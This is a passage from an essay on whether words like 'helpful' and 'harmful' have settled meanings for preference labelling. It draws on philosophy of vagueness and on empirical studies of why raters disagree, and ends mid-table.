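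The result in the last row looks odd: one of the two responses is more helpful, but there is no fact about which. It follows from Fine's method because the method keeps classical logic, on which "the blob is pink or it isn't" is always true. This could mislead a developer into thinking that, because one response has to be better, enough raters will eventually reveal which.

On this account, a reward model or a rater can be right or wrong about the pair Y and Y2, but not about the pair X and Y. If sixty raters prefer a fluent response that is less informative and less usable than the alternative, all sixty are wrong. The same applies to pairs that nobody has labelled.

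Ordinary training can rank all the settled pairs correctly even when raters read "helpful" differently. Suppose each rater applies some acceptable reading without error, and response A beats response B on every reading. Then every rater who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A has a higher Borda score than B. If pairs are drawn evenly from the pool, the ideal fit therefore ranks A above B. But the fit also ranks the unsettled pairs, and the scores don't show which pairs are settled. When the pool included the paraphrase, the fitted scores put Y ahead of Y2 by 1.55 and X ahead of Y2 by 1.24. The word "helpful" supports the first ranking but not the second, since forty raters preferred Y2 to X.

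How many pairs are settled depends on which readings are acceptable, and adding a reading can never increase the number. Two readings that ranked responses independently would agree on half of all pairs, and five would all agree on only one pair in sixteen. Real readings of "helpful" overlap far more than that, as they all rule out gibberish. But it is unclear whether "comforting" is an acceptable reading. Someone frightened about a debt might well call a comforting reply helpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls this general problem higher-order vagueness. Twilight lies between day and night, but it is also unclear when twilight begins, and the boundary between settled and unsettled pairs is unclear in the same way.

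A pluralist can object that "helpful" is ambiguous, like "child", which can mean offspring of any age or only young offspring. People who use an ambiguous word can say which sense they meant, and what they said is then true or false in that sense. The same encyclopedia entry suggests a way to tell ambiguity from vagueness. Learning that a word has a second sense gives you no reason to take back what you said with it, but learning that your example was a borderline case does. Researchers could try this on the sixty raters by telling them that many competent English speakers call the plan more helpful, and explaining why. If the sixty reply that they meant "informative", the pluralist is right about them. If they become less sure that either response is more helpful, the word's meaning was probably unsettled for them all along.

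### A slightly better plan

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives the standard argument against scoring two responses as equal whenever neither is better. She calls it the small-improvement argument. Suppose a career as a corporate lawyer and a career as a philosopher are described in enough detail that neither seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the career in philosophy. If the two careers had been exactly equal, even a small improvement would have made the legal career better.

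Let Y+ be the plan with the lender's opening hours added. It is better than Y. If it still isn't better than X, then X and Y weren't tied, and no scores can represent the situation:

- Neither X nor Y is better, so s(X) = s(Y).
- Y+ is better than Y, so s(Y+) > s(Y).
- It follows that s(Y+) > s(X), which would make Y+ better than X.

*Incommensurability and Vagueness*, by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, makes the general point that you can't represent how two things compare by giving each a number if they are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

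The same pattern can appear in labels. Suppose raters split evenly between X and Y, 95% of them prefer Y+ to Y, and 52% prefer Y+ to X. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit these labels, because if it gives X and Y equal scores, it must also predict that 95% prefer Y+ to X. In the 1950s, decision theorists were discussing versions of the argument that apply to preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

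The false tie affects what the chatbot says after reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward model gives X and Y the same score and Y+ a score 0.2 higher. If the starting chatbot gives X and Y+ equally often and β is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives Y+ about 88% of the time, so including the opening hours largely determines whether people in debt get an explanation or a plan.

Suppose again that X scores 3 for informativeness and 1 for usability, and Y scores 1 and 3. Give informativeness a weight of w and usability a weight of 1 − w. X's total is then 1 + 2w and Y's is 3 − 2w, so X wins if w is above one half. Suppose ordinary usage permits any w from 0.3 to 0.8. If an editor changes both of Y's scores by d points, Y is better on every permitted weighting only when d is above 1.2, and worse on every permitted weighting only when d is below −0.8. Between those values, X wins on some permitted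 weightings and Y wins on others, so the word's ordinary usage doesn't settle which is better. The slightest change to Y's scores would break an exact tie, but this indeterminacy can persist through much larger changes. A model with two scores and a range of weights could represent it and flag the pair as undecided.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that "better" is vague, so that it is neither true nor false that Y+ is better than X. The calculation with weights fits this well. Chang thinks it is plainly false that either is better, and also false that they are equal. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". To show that things on a par are still comparable, she starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo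 and ends with a terrible one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the terrible sculptor, so they are comparable. A tiny difference in one respect surely can't make comparable artists incomparable. Working back up the series, Mozart and Michelangelo must therefore be comparable too.

The encyclopedia also describes Rabinowicz's account of parity, on which two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If X and its alternative are on a par, the sixty raters and the forty both have permissible preferences, and a score that puts X ahead turns one of those preferences into a ranking that everyone is supposed to accept. On Broome's view, developers could fix this problem by making the word more precise, but on Chang's they would have to choose even if the word were precise.

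### Concepts that people keep fighting over

Physicists found two candidates for what "mass" refers to and gave them separate names. People don't seem to do this with "democracy" or "art". Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why. He imagined a game rather like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the "champions" are whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in accuracy, and others in height or spin. Each has loyal supporters who call it the true champions and try to win over everybody else. The supporters all understand the game, and each side has respectable arguments, but there is no general method for deciding between them.

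Gallie thought that a concept works like this when people use it to praise an achievement with several parts, when they can reasonably rank those parts in different orders, and when nobody can predict how the achievement will change with future circumstances. They also have to know that others use the concept differently, and to defend their own use against other uses. "Democracy" can refer mainly to the power to vote a government out, to equal access to office, or to taking part in political life. "Social justice" is the closest of these examples to the debt case because Gallie gives it only two main descriptions, one about rewarding merit and the other about giving everyone who cooperates a decent life.

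A critic could say that the speed team and the accuracy team are pursuing different aims and would stop arguing if they realized this. Gallie answers that all the teams learned the game by imitating the same original players, whose authority they still accept. He adds that the rivalry may be why the play keeps improving, since the speed team might never have become so fast without opponents to impress.

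"Helpful" meets only some of these conditions. It is a word of praise, advice can be good in several ways, and no one knows what people will ask chatbots in five years. Good doctors, librarians and friends might even serve as the original exemplars. But raters working alone mostly don't know that other raters read the word differently, and they have nobody to argue with. Gallie's account fits the labels much less well than it fits the arguments between developers, critics and governments about what chatbots should do.

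Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, make the stronger claim that "alignment" is an empty signifier. The term comes from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau and means a word without a fixed referent that people can unite around because each group gives it its own meaning. They point out that hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values as long as nobody says what that involves. But a team that wants to collect labels has to say what it involves, and must then decide whose values to use.

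Their survey of datasets found that some teams collected ratings without defining the terms they asked about. One evaluation asked people how well an edited response was aligned with human values, without defining the phrase. Another team, at Anthropic, declined to define "harmful" because it considered the concept complex and subjective, but still reported how often raters agreed. Such a figure is hard to interpret, since low agreement could come from careless raters or from the missing definition.

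"Helpful" isn't empty in this sense, because a page of gibberish doesn't help anyone with a debt, whoever uses the word. The emptiness Kirk and colleagues describe seems to be a matter of degree, with "aligned with human values" near the empty end and "gives the correct phone number" near the other.

### Three definitions of harm

Philosophers haven't agreed on how to define harm, though "harmful" may sound more like a plain factual term than "helpful" does. Three of the main proposals are that something harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, if it leaves you worse off than you were before, or if it causes you to be in a bad state, such as severe pain.

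Suppose we can score how well a person's life is going. A user with a debt is at 5, and would fall to 2 if the chatbot gave no answer. A soothing reply leads the user to make small payments and end up at 4. A blunt reply causes a week of severe anxiety, after which the user gets proper help and ends up at 6. A third reply recommends a fraudulent lender and leaves the user penniless and distraught, at 0.

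| Definition of harm | Soothing reply | Blunt reply | Fraudulent lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off than without the reply | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Worse off than before | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Causes a bad state | No harm | Harm | Harm |

Raters who agree about what happens to the user could still disagree about whether the soothing or the blunt reply is more harmful. They could choose either reply, or refuse to choose, and a serious philosophical theory would support them in each case. But they would all call the fraudulent lender harmful.

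Each definition has awkward consequences. A drug that slows an incurable disease leaves patients worse off than before, but it doesn't seem to harm them. A brilliant mathematician who is left with average abilities after a brain injury isn't in a bad state, but has surely been harmed. In a 2012 paper, *Doing Away with Harm*, the philosopher Ben Bradley gives an example that is a problem for the first definition. Batman buys golf clubs as a present for Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by that definition Batman has harmed him, but Batman seems only to have failed to do him a favour.

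Chatbots that refuse requests raise the same problem. If a chatbot won't discuss the debt, the user is no worse off than with no chatbot, but much worse off than with a good answer. Whether the refusal is harmless depends on what it is compared with, and a rater who sees two responses side by side may well compare them with each other.

Bradley concludes that no definition of harm can do everything people want from the concept, and that moral philosophers should replace it with better-defined ones. Developers could follow this advice by asking raters whether a response would leave the user worse off than no response, and separately whether it would cause distress. These questions are clearer, and experts could check some of the answers. But developers would still need a way to weigh the answers when a chatbot has to choose between a soothing reply and a blunt one, and people argued about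 harm partly to settle those weights. One can also agree with Bradley that nothing fits the word "harm" perfectly and still keep using it, just as people said many true things with Newton's "mass" although nothing fitted that word perfectly either.

### Disputes about how to use a word

People who argue over what is "helpful" think they disagree, which gave externalists a good argument that the word has a shared meaning. In 2013 the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell offered another explanation, that people can mean different things by a word and still disagree, because they may be arguing over how to use it.

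Plunkett and Sundell take an example from Peter Ludlow in which sports commentators are listing the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. One includes Secretariat, a racehorse, and another objects that Secretariat wasn't an athlete. Both know how fast the horse ran. They may well apply "athlete" by different rules, one of which covers animals, so that each says something true by his own rule. They are still in conflict because each is arguing for his own use of the word, which matters to them because an athlete gets a kind of respect that a fast animal doesn't. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

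The accountants and the social workers could be doing the same thing. If they stopped saying "helpful" and talked only about what is informative and what is usable, they would presumably still argue about which response to send. That suggests they disagreed about what to do for the user and were using the word to argue about it.

If preference labels work like this, choosing X is partly a proposal that chatbots should count this kind of response as helpful. Developers who treat the label as a measurement would then be misreading it, and a procedure for hearing proposals, such as a fair vote or a discussion, would suit it better. A target might emerge from such a procedure where none existed before. (OpenAI's researchers, who agreed about 95% of the time on summaries that they had discussed, may have produced one in this way.)

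But most labelling is hard to describe as negotiation. The commentators hear each other and can give reasons, while a rater clicks on a response and moves on to the next pair. Plunkett and Sundell can partly answer this objection, because they don't require people to realise that they are negotiating. Still, a contractor who is trying to guess what the developers want isn't proposing anything, and we can't tell from the label whether a rater was guessing or proposing. At most, their account shows that when raters are convinced they disagree, this is weak evidence that they share a meaning.

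### Boundaries that nobody can find

In his 1994 book *Vagueness*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that all these unsettled cases have answers. On his view, vague words have sharp boundaries, but we can't know where they are. An exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, and there is likewise a fact about whether X is more helpful than Y. A *primer on vagueness* posted to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics reports that most theorists find this view "fantastic", because it is hard to see how ordinary usage could draw such precise lines. The view's main attraction is that it keeps ordinary logic and ordinary truth, so every statement is either true or false.

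Williamson argues that the boundary would be unknowable because a word's meaning depends on how people use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to follow, and slightly different usage would have moved the boundary slightly. Suppose the weight on informativeness in the true meaning of "helpful" is 0.501, so that X is just better than Y. If a few thousand people had spoken a little differently, the weight might have been 0.499. Raters would have judged as they do now, and those who chose X would have been wrong. So even raters who correctly choose X are right only by luck and don't know that X is better.

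On this view, developers have a definite target, but no number of labels could help them hit it, at least for close pairs. The view also answers the small-improvement argument. If X is slightly better or slightly worse than Y, then Y+ may or may not be better than X, and people who deny that it is better have confused not knowing whether it is better with knowing that it isn't. Chang replies that this can't be right about every case. When you compare a cup of coffee with a cup of jasmine tea, you know everything relevant about which tastes better to you, and it may still be that neither does, even after a small improvement to the tea. Her reply is strong for tastes but weaker for the debt pair, because there the raters don't know many relevant facts, including what happens to people who read long explanations.

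A developer who accepts Williamson's view can treat the debt pair as a matter of uncertainty, perhaps giving X a 60% chance of being the more helpful response and training accordingly. If the developer instead thinks there is no fact about which response is more helpful, the 60% can't be the probability that X is. Both developers can calculate the same number from the same labels, and they might end up with the same reward model.

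Both can also rely on the many pairs that aren't close. Papineau (1996) makes a related point about scientific terms, whose definitions are often imprecise because nobody has decided which assumptions belong in them. The imprecision matters only when the possible versions of a definition don't all pick out the same thing, and he thinks this may have happened with "belief". If the brain turns out to lack the internal states that some people include in the definition of a belief, there is no definite answer to whether beliefs exist.

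The lack of a single meaning for "helpful" does no harm for a question about when a bank opens, or in the many ordinary comparisons where one response is wrong, rambling or irrelevant. Developers could ask raters to mark the other pairs as undecided and leave them out of training, but the reward model would still score such pairs, and a chatbot has to give some answer to a person asking about a debt. How often the problem arises depends on why raters disagree, which researchers can investigate.

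## Evidence on why raters disagree

Researchers who collect labels used to treat disagreement mostly as a fault to correct. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against this in 2015, and *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the point that disagreement can also come from ambiguous material and differences in interpretation. By 2022 the idea had a name, "human label variation", which *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) credits to Barbara Plank. Two datasets about chatbots followed. DICES (2023) records raters' backgrounds and their judgements of how safe responses are, and PRISM (2024) collected the opinions of 1,500 people from 75 countries.

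Until recently, most ordinary preference datasets had only one rater per pair or included only a combined verdict. Some now include separate verdicts from several raters. Some researchers have also checked whether raters give the same verdict when they see the same pair again.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

Raters could split over the debt pair for at least five reasons. Some may have misread a response or clicked the wrong one. Some may have no settled opinion and pick whichever response they happen to prefer at the time. Others may share a scale but use different cut-offs, like two teachers who rank essays identically but disagree about how good an essay has to be to pass. Raters may also interpret "helpful" differently. Or they may all take it to mean "leaves the user better off" and expect the same results from each response, but disagree because some care more about the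 user's next week and others about the next ten years.

| Cause | What would reveal it | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater answers differently the second time and admits the mistake | One shared standard, applied with errors |
| No settled opinion | The rater's answer changes with time or wording, and the rater regards neither answer as a mistake | Nothing definite to learn about that pair |
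| Different cut-offs | Raters put responses in the same order but draw the line in different places | A shared standard for the order, but not for the line |
| Different readings | Raters repeat their answers, but agree once a more specific question replaces the word | Several standards, or one meaning that some raters have wrong |
| Different values | Raters repeat their answers and still disagree after settling what the word means and what each response would do | A vote, or several standards |

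People who think the designers set the target can accept any of these explanations for why raters disagree. The cause still matters to them in practice, because better instructions can correct a misreading but can't change a rater's values.

Asking the same rater twice can therefore expose slips and unsettled opinions, but it can't distinguish the other three causes.

Different cut-offs can't explain why raters split over the debt pair. If all hundred raters ranked the two responses the same way, they would all choose the same one, however strict they were. Cut-offs matter when raters score one response at a time, or label it harmful or safe. They also matter when one response answers a risky question and the other refuses, because the choice then depends on how much risk a rater will accept.

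### What people disagree about when they compare responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to find the causes of disagreement. The researchers, a different team from the one that built Community Alignment, obtained the individual raters' labels for two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked one as slightly or significantly better, or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the overall helpfulness of both responses in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a rater's two scores as a preference.

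They counted a pair as *diverging* if raters favoured different responses, but left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement was 0.27 and 0.39 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. (As with Fleiss' kappa, 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.)

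The 39% doesn't rule out carelessness. If one response is plainly better but each of four raters clicks the wrong one 10% of the time, they would still split on about 34% of such pairs. The low kappas are harder to explain this way. If there are two equally common labels and slips are independent, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels that are slips. Values of 0.27 and 0.39 would then require slips in about 24% and 19% of labels. Those rates are high for people who are paying attention, though they are only a rough guide because these datasets have more than two possible labels.

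To identify why raters disagreed, the researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories in the same way.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt doesn't specify the task fully | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
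| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because raters can disagree about a pair for more than one reason. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes and perspectives, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of them.

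Length ranks first among the reasons for disagreement in both datasets. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. Much as in the debt case, a rater who picks the short answer may think "helpful" means "easy to use", or may just dislike long answers.

Unclear prompts can divide raters who have the same standard of helpfulness, because the raters may disagree about what the user wanted. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a kind of database software. One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt. The user could clarify the request in a sentence, so this kind of disagreement is consistent with the view that raters share one standard. The category for errors in the responses also fits that view. When both responses name the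 wrong algorithm, for instance, a rater may miss one of the errors or think it matters less.

The table has no row for rater errors such as misplaced clicks, which the researchers couldn't easily have identified because they inferred causes by reading the pairs. Almost any two responses differ in length, so researchers could cite length to explain almost any disagreement. To show that length causes disagreement, they would need to check whether raters disagree less often when the lengths are similar. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58), and in a sample of 50, an observed share of 38% is compatible with a true share of about 25% to 51%.

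The reward models provide some independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, using either majority verdicts or every rater's label, and tested them on new pairs. The figures below are the average probability that a model gave to whichever response it favoured, so 0.5 would mean no preference.

| How raters had judged the pair | MultiPref, majority verdicts | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority verdicts | HelpSteer2, every label |
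|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Preferences diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Some strongly preferred each response | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models scored the two responses about as far apart on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every label narrowed the gaps overall but hardly helped the models distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. If raters split mainly because the responses were about equally good, a model that had learned the shared standard should have scored them close together, as it did to some extent with ties. Disputed pairs therefore look more like pairs with a large difference that people value differently than like near-ties. This evidence is weak, though, because the models matched individual raters' choices only about two-thirds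 of the time.

Models that output a range of scores could detect some disagreements between raters from the text alone. Given one pair of responses that raters disagreed on and one that they agreed on, the best of these models identified the disputed pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. Random misclicks wouldn't be predictable from the text, so something about the responses must cause some of the disagreement.

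### Raters who disagree with themselves

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference labels contain them too, along with *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

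A striking example comes from PRISM. A user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater's opinion about greetings probably doesn't explain those scores, unless the rater was comparing the reply with different alternatives each time.

The researchers found 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave identical responses from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This might be a constructed preference, because the reply could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another.

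These proportions are weak evidence about preference labels in general. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the cases because the scores differed, so it can't be used to estimate how often raters are inconsistent. They also classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. All 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, which was almost inevitable under this method.

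Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made roughly the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

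This is better evidence of unsettled opinion than the greeting, because the researchers selected the prompts for similarity, regardless of their scores. But the average score for the reactor prompts also fell from 80 to 65. Raters as a group evidently found "ignoring alarms" worse, and some may have thought it was a different request.

For 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent raters changes whether the majority scores the prompt above 50. The researchers measured inconsistency by sorting prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and comparing how much a rater's scores varied within each theme with how much they varied in random selections of the same rater's scores. But Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen prompts that range from benign to harmful. By this measure, a rater who gives a low score to a question about preventing self-harm and a high score to a request for methods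 looks inconsistent, while one who scores both highly because of the topic looks consistent. This could explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average.

The 18.6% figure also appears to combine two results. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of raters changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make up nearly 19% of prompts, but only the 17 changes came from removing inconsistent raters. Some close verdicts would probably change with any new selection of raters.

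Raters also show signs of indecision when they compare responses directly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing. Those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with other raters more often, while those who reread a response agreed more often. Going back and forth suggests that a rater finds the choice hard, but it doesn't show whether the rater has no opinion or is weighing two things that both matter.

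### Why consistent raters may mean different things

In psychology, a question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in different groups. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that "Which is more helpful?" has it. Some raters may take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or actionable. Each rater could still pass every test of consistency over time, wording and order, so the problem would show up only when comparing raters.

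Researchers have to look for this problem in other ways. One method, called differential item functioning, matches people who answer most questions alike and looks for questions on which their groups still differ. For example, accountants and social workers might agree about nearly every pair of responses except those that trade information for usability. But a difference in values could produce the same pattern, so researchers would probably have to ask the raters what they meant.

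For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, raters reviewed their own disagreements. Before the review, they had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment, and raters usually accepted that the other interpretation was valid.

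That supports the view that raters who appear to disagree often share a standard. But the interpretations concerned the comments, as with the PostgreSQL prompt, and people can agree about what "toxic" means while disagreeing about whether someone was joking.

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about words themselves. The researchers asked 1,799 people which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Each person answered 36 questions about one target twice, and the two answers matched in 88% of cases. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical method that adds another group only if the improvement in fit justifies it.

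The researchers found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Their estimates for the wider population were higher, which they summarise as at least ten to thirty variants of common nouns. A second experiment, in which people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", produced similar numbers. The method allows for people answering inconsistently, so slips are unlikely to explain the groups.

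Marti and colleagues also report that different people agreed only 50% of the time on average, and as little as 33% of the time for individual words. These figures must measure something other than how often two people gave the same answer, because if a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%.

It is debatable whether these groups have different *meanings* for "finch". An externalist can say that they all refer to finches and only have different beliefs about them. Two people could disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale and still call the same birds finches. People's ideas about helpfulness may have more influence on what they call "helpful", but the experiment didn't test words of that kind.

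Participants in the study guessed that about two-thirds of people would agree with them, at most levels of actual agreement. Even those whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority. If people overestimate agreement this badly, the accountants' and social workers' confidence that they mean the same thing by "helpful" is poor evidence that they do.

### The same order with different cut-offs

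Judgements of harm provide better evidence for cut-offs. For Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, four people with experience of disability scored the harmfulness of 175 prompts from 1 to 5. The raters' median scores ranged from 2 to 4, so some were much stricter than others. Yet they ranked the twelve categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. This is what the teachers' essays would look like, with one order and several pass marks. (The study also reports that raters scored the categories closest to their own disability highest. That effect must be small if the rankings were so similar.)

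A ranking of categories can hide a lot of disagreement about particular cases. Two of the four raters labelled each of 525 responses as harmful or safe, and their labels differed on 27% of the responses, with an average kappa of 0.31.

Raters using different cut-offs for "harmful" could alone produce figures like these. Suppose a lenient rater calls 10% of responses harmful, and a strict rater calls the same 10% harmful plus another 25%. They will disagree on 25% of responses, with a kappa of 0.34, and the strict rater will say "harmful" in every dispute. Confirming that cut-offs explain the disagreement would require the individual labels, which Kim and colleagues are withholding to protect the raters' privacy.

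Agreement was especially low on pity (a kappa of 0.09) and on erasure, or ignoring a disability where it matters (0.18). It was highest on physical harm and stereotyping. Perhaps more of the pitying responses fell near raters' cut-offs. But raters may also have interpreted pity differently, disagreeing about whether it includes praising someone's courage.

In other tasks, raters don't even rank outputs in the same order. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses the scores that three raters gave to eight systems for generating emotional text. The raters differed in strictness, with average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, but the correlations between their scores were also only about 0.17. Adding a point to all of one rater's scores wouldn't change a correlation, so strictness can't explain correlations that low. The raters also disagreed about the systems so much that the study couldn't identify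 the best one.

In HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, three raters labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza and colleagues found that raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and that 43% of these disagreements were only between "hateful" and "offensive". If raters had picked labels at random, a quarter of the disputed posts would have split that way. The researchers take this as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places.

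Raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of cases where two raters labeled one of these posts differently, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some raters highlighted identical words and still chose different labels. They were apparently looking at the same evidence, which makes careless reading a less likely explanation for their disagreement.

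Raters who highlight the same words may still be using different scales. One might call a post hateful if it is very offensive, while another might call it hateful if it attacks a group, even politely. Both would highlight the same slur. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to distinguish different thresholds from noise.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) followed each rater across many items in GoEmotions, a dataset of text labelled with emotions. It found that raters differed in where they divided neighbouring emotions, and that these differences recurred from item to item. The differences remained after the analysis allowed for how many labels each rater tended to give, which matters because a rater who gives few labels can look like someone with a radically different interpretation. These results suggest stable differences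 rather than slips, but a rater with a stricter cut-off for anger would often give the same labels as one who means something narrower by anger.

### Background, values and answers people can live with

If people disagree because their values differ, their backgrounds might predict their judgements. DICES and PRISM recruited varied raters partly so that researchers could study this. Li and colleagues object that neither dataset systematically targets the cases people are likely to disagree about, and they chose the prompts in PluriHarms to target those cases.

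The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to interact, for example by letting the effect of education depend on a person's concern for others. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Raters who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated raters gave lower ones.

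Background explains more than 2.3% of the disagreement, because the 2.3% is a share of all the variation, including variation between prompts. If half the variation were between prompts, background would explain about 5% of the rest. The 6.9% could be too high, since the model used 24 predictors to describe only 100 people. Either way, most of the disagreement was between people with similar backgrounds, much as Ali and colleagues found with groups defined by sex, ethnicity and politics.

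People may still have stable values that their backgrounds don't reveal. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to predict an individual's scores for 50 prompts from scores for the other 100. Its average error was 25.4 points when given the group's average scores and 19.6 when given the individual's own. So raters differ in ways that carry over to new prompts. But an individual's own scores would also improve the predictions if that person scored everything 20 points higher than average, so the improvement could come from cut-offs as well as values.

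Some raters may appear to disagree only because they have to choose one response. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people judged each prompt, and each could accept as many of its three responses as they liked. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. For example, people may accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, as the year of Malaysia's independence.

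That 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if those approvals had been random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority approval. The study therefore shows that people accept many answers when they are free to, but it doesn't show that majorities formed around particular interpretations. People who accept both answers may also still prefer one. Still, if most of the hundred raters in the debt case would have been content with either response, a 60-40 split would exaggerate how much they disagreed.

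### How much each cause explains

Mistakes probably explain a minority of disagreements. When the raters in *ToxiREX* explained their differences, mistakes accounted for 2% to 21% of cases, depending on the question. Raters could make more mistakes when comparing long chatbot responses, since they have more text to misread, and the categories in Zhang and colleagues don't cover such mistakes.

Unsettled opinion could explain more of the disagreement. The best available evidence is from PluriHarms, where 17% of paired harm scores on nearly equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points, but that figure comes from only three pairs of prompts. It can't be converted into a share of the disputes in MultiPref, where raters compared two responses and could declare a tie instead of scoring harm.

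Different cut-offs may well be the largest cause of disagreement about harm. If so, a developer could learn a fairly reliable order from the labels but would have to choose where to draw the line. Cut-offs matter much less for helpfulness because raters usually choose between two responses. The most common disputes about helpfulness are over length, format and taste, so the main possible causes are different readings and different values. The evidence doesn't yet show which of these matters more.

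Researchers could find out why the raters disagreed by giving the same people the debt pair twice, some weeks apart, and letting them answer "either is fine". They would then ask those who gave the same answer both times which response the chatbot should send. If the sixty and the forty agreed on that, they would have differed only over the word "helpful"; otherwise, a clearer definition of the word wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

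## Evidence on what the network adds to the labels

Raters label only a tiny share of the responses that a reward model will have to score. The network scores the rest using features of text that it learned before it was trained on any labels, and its design limits how it can combine them. If one reading of "helpful" were much easier to learn than the others, a network might learn it even from labels that reflect several readings. It might also learn to reward something no rater intended, such as length.

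### A response that everyone prefers and the model ranks last

Suppose a reward model scores each response by a weighted sum of just two features, detail and clarity. A hundred raters compare three answers to the user with the debt: a full guide, a shorter guide and some rough notes. Sixty raters value detail and clarity equally. The other forty like clarity but dislike detail. Nobody has labelled the fourth answer, a single clear paragraph.

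| Response | Detail | Clarity | Value to the sixty (detail + clarity) | Value to the forty (clarity − 2 × detail) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
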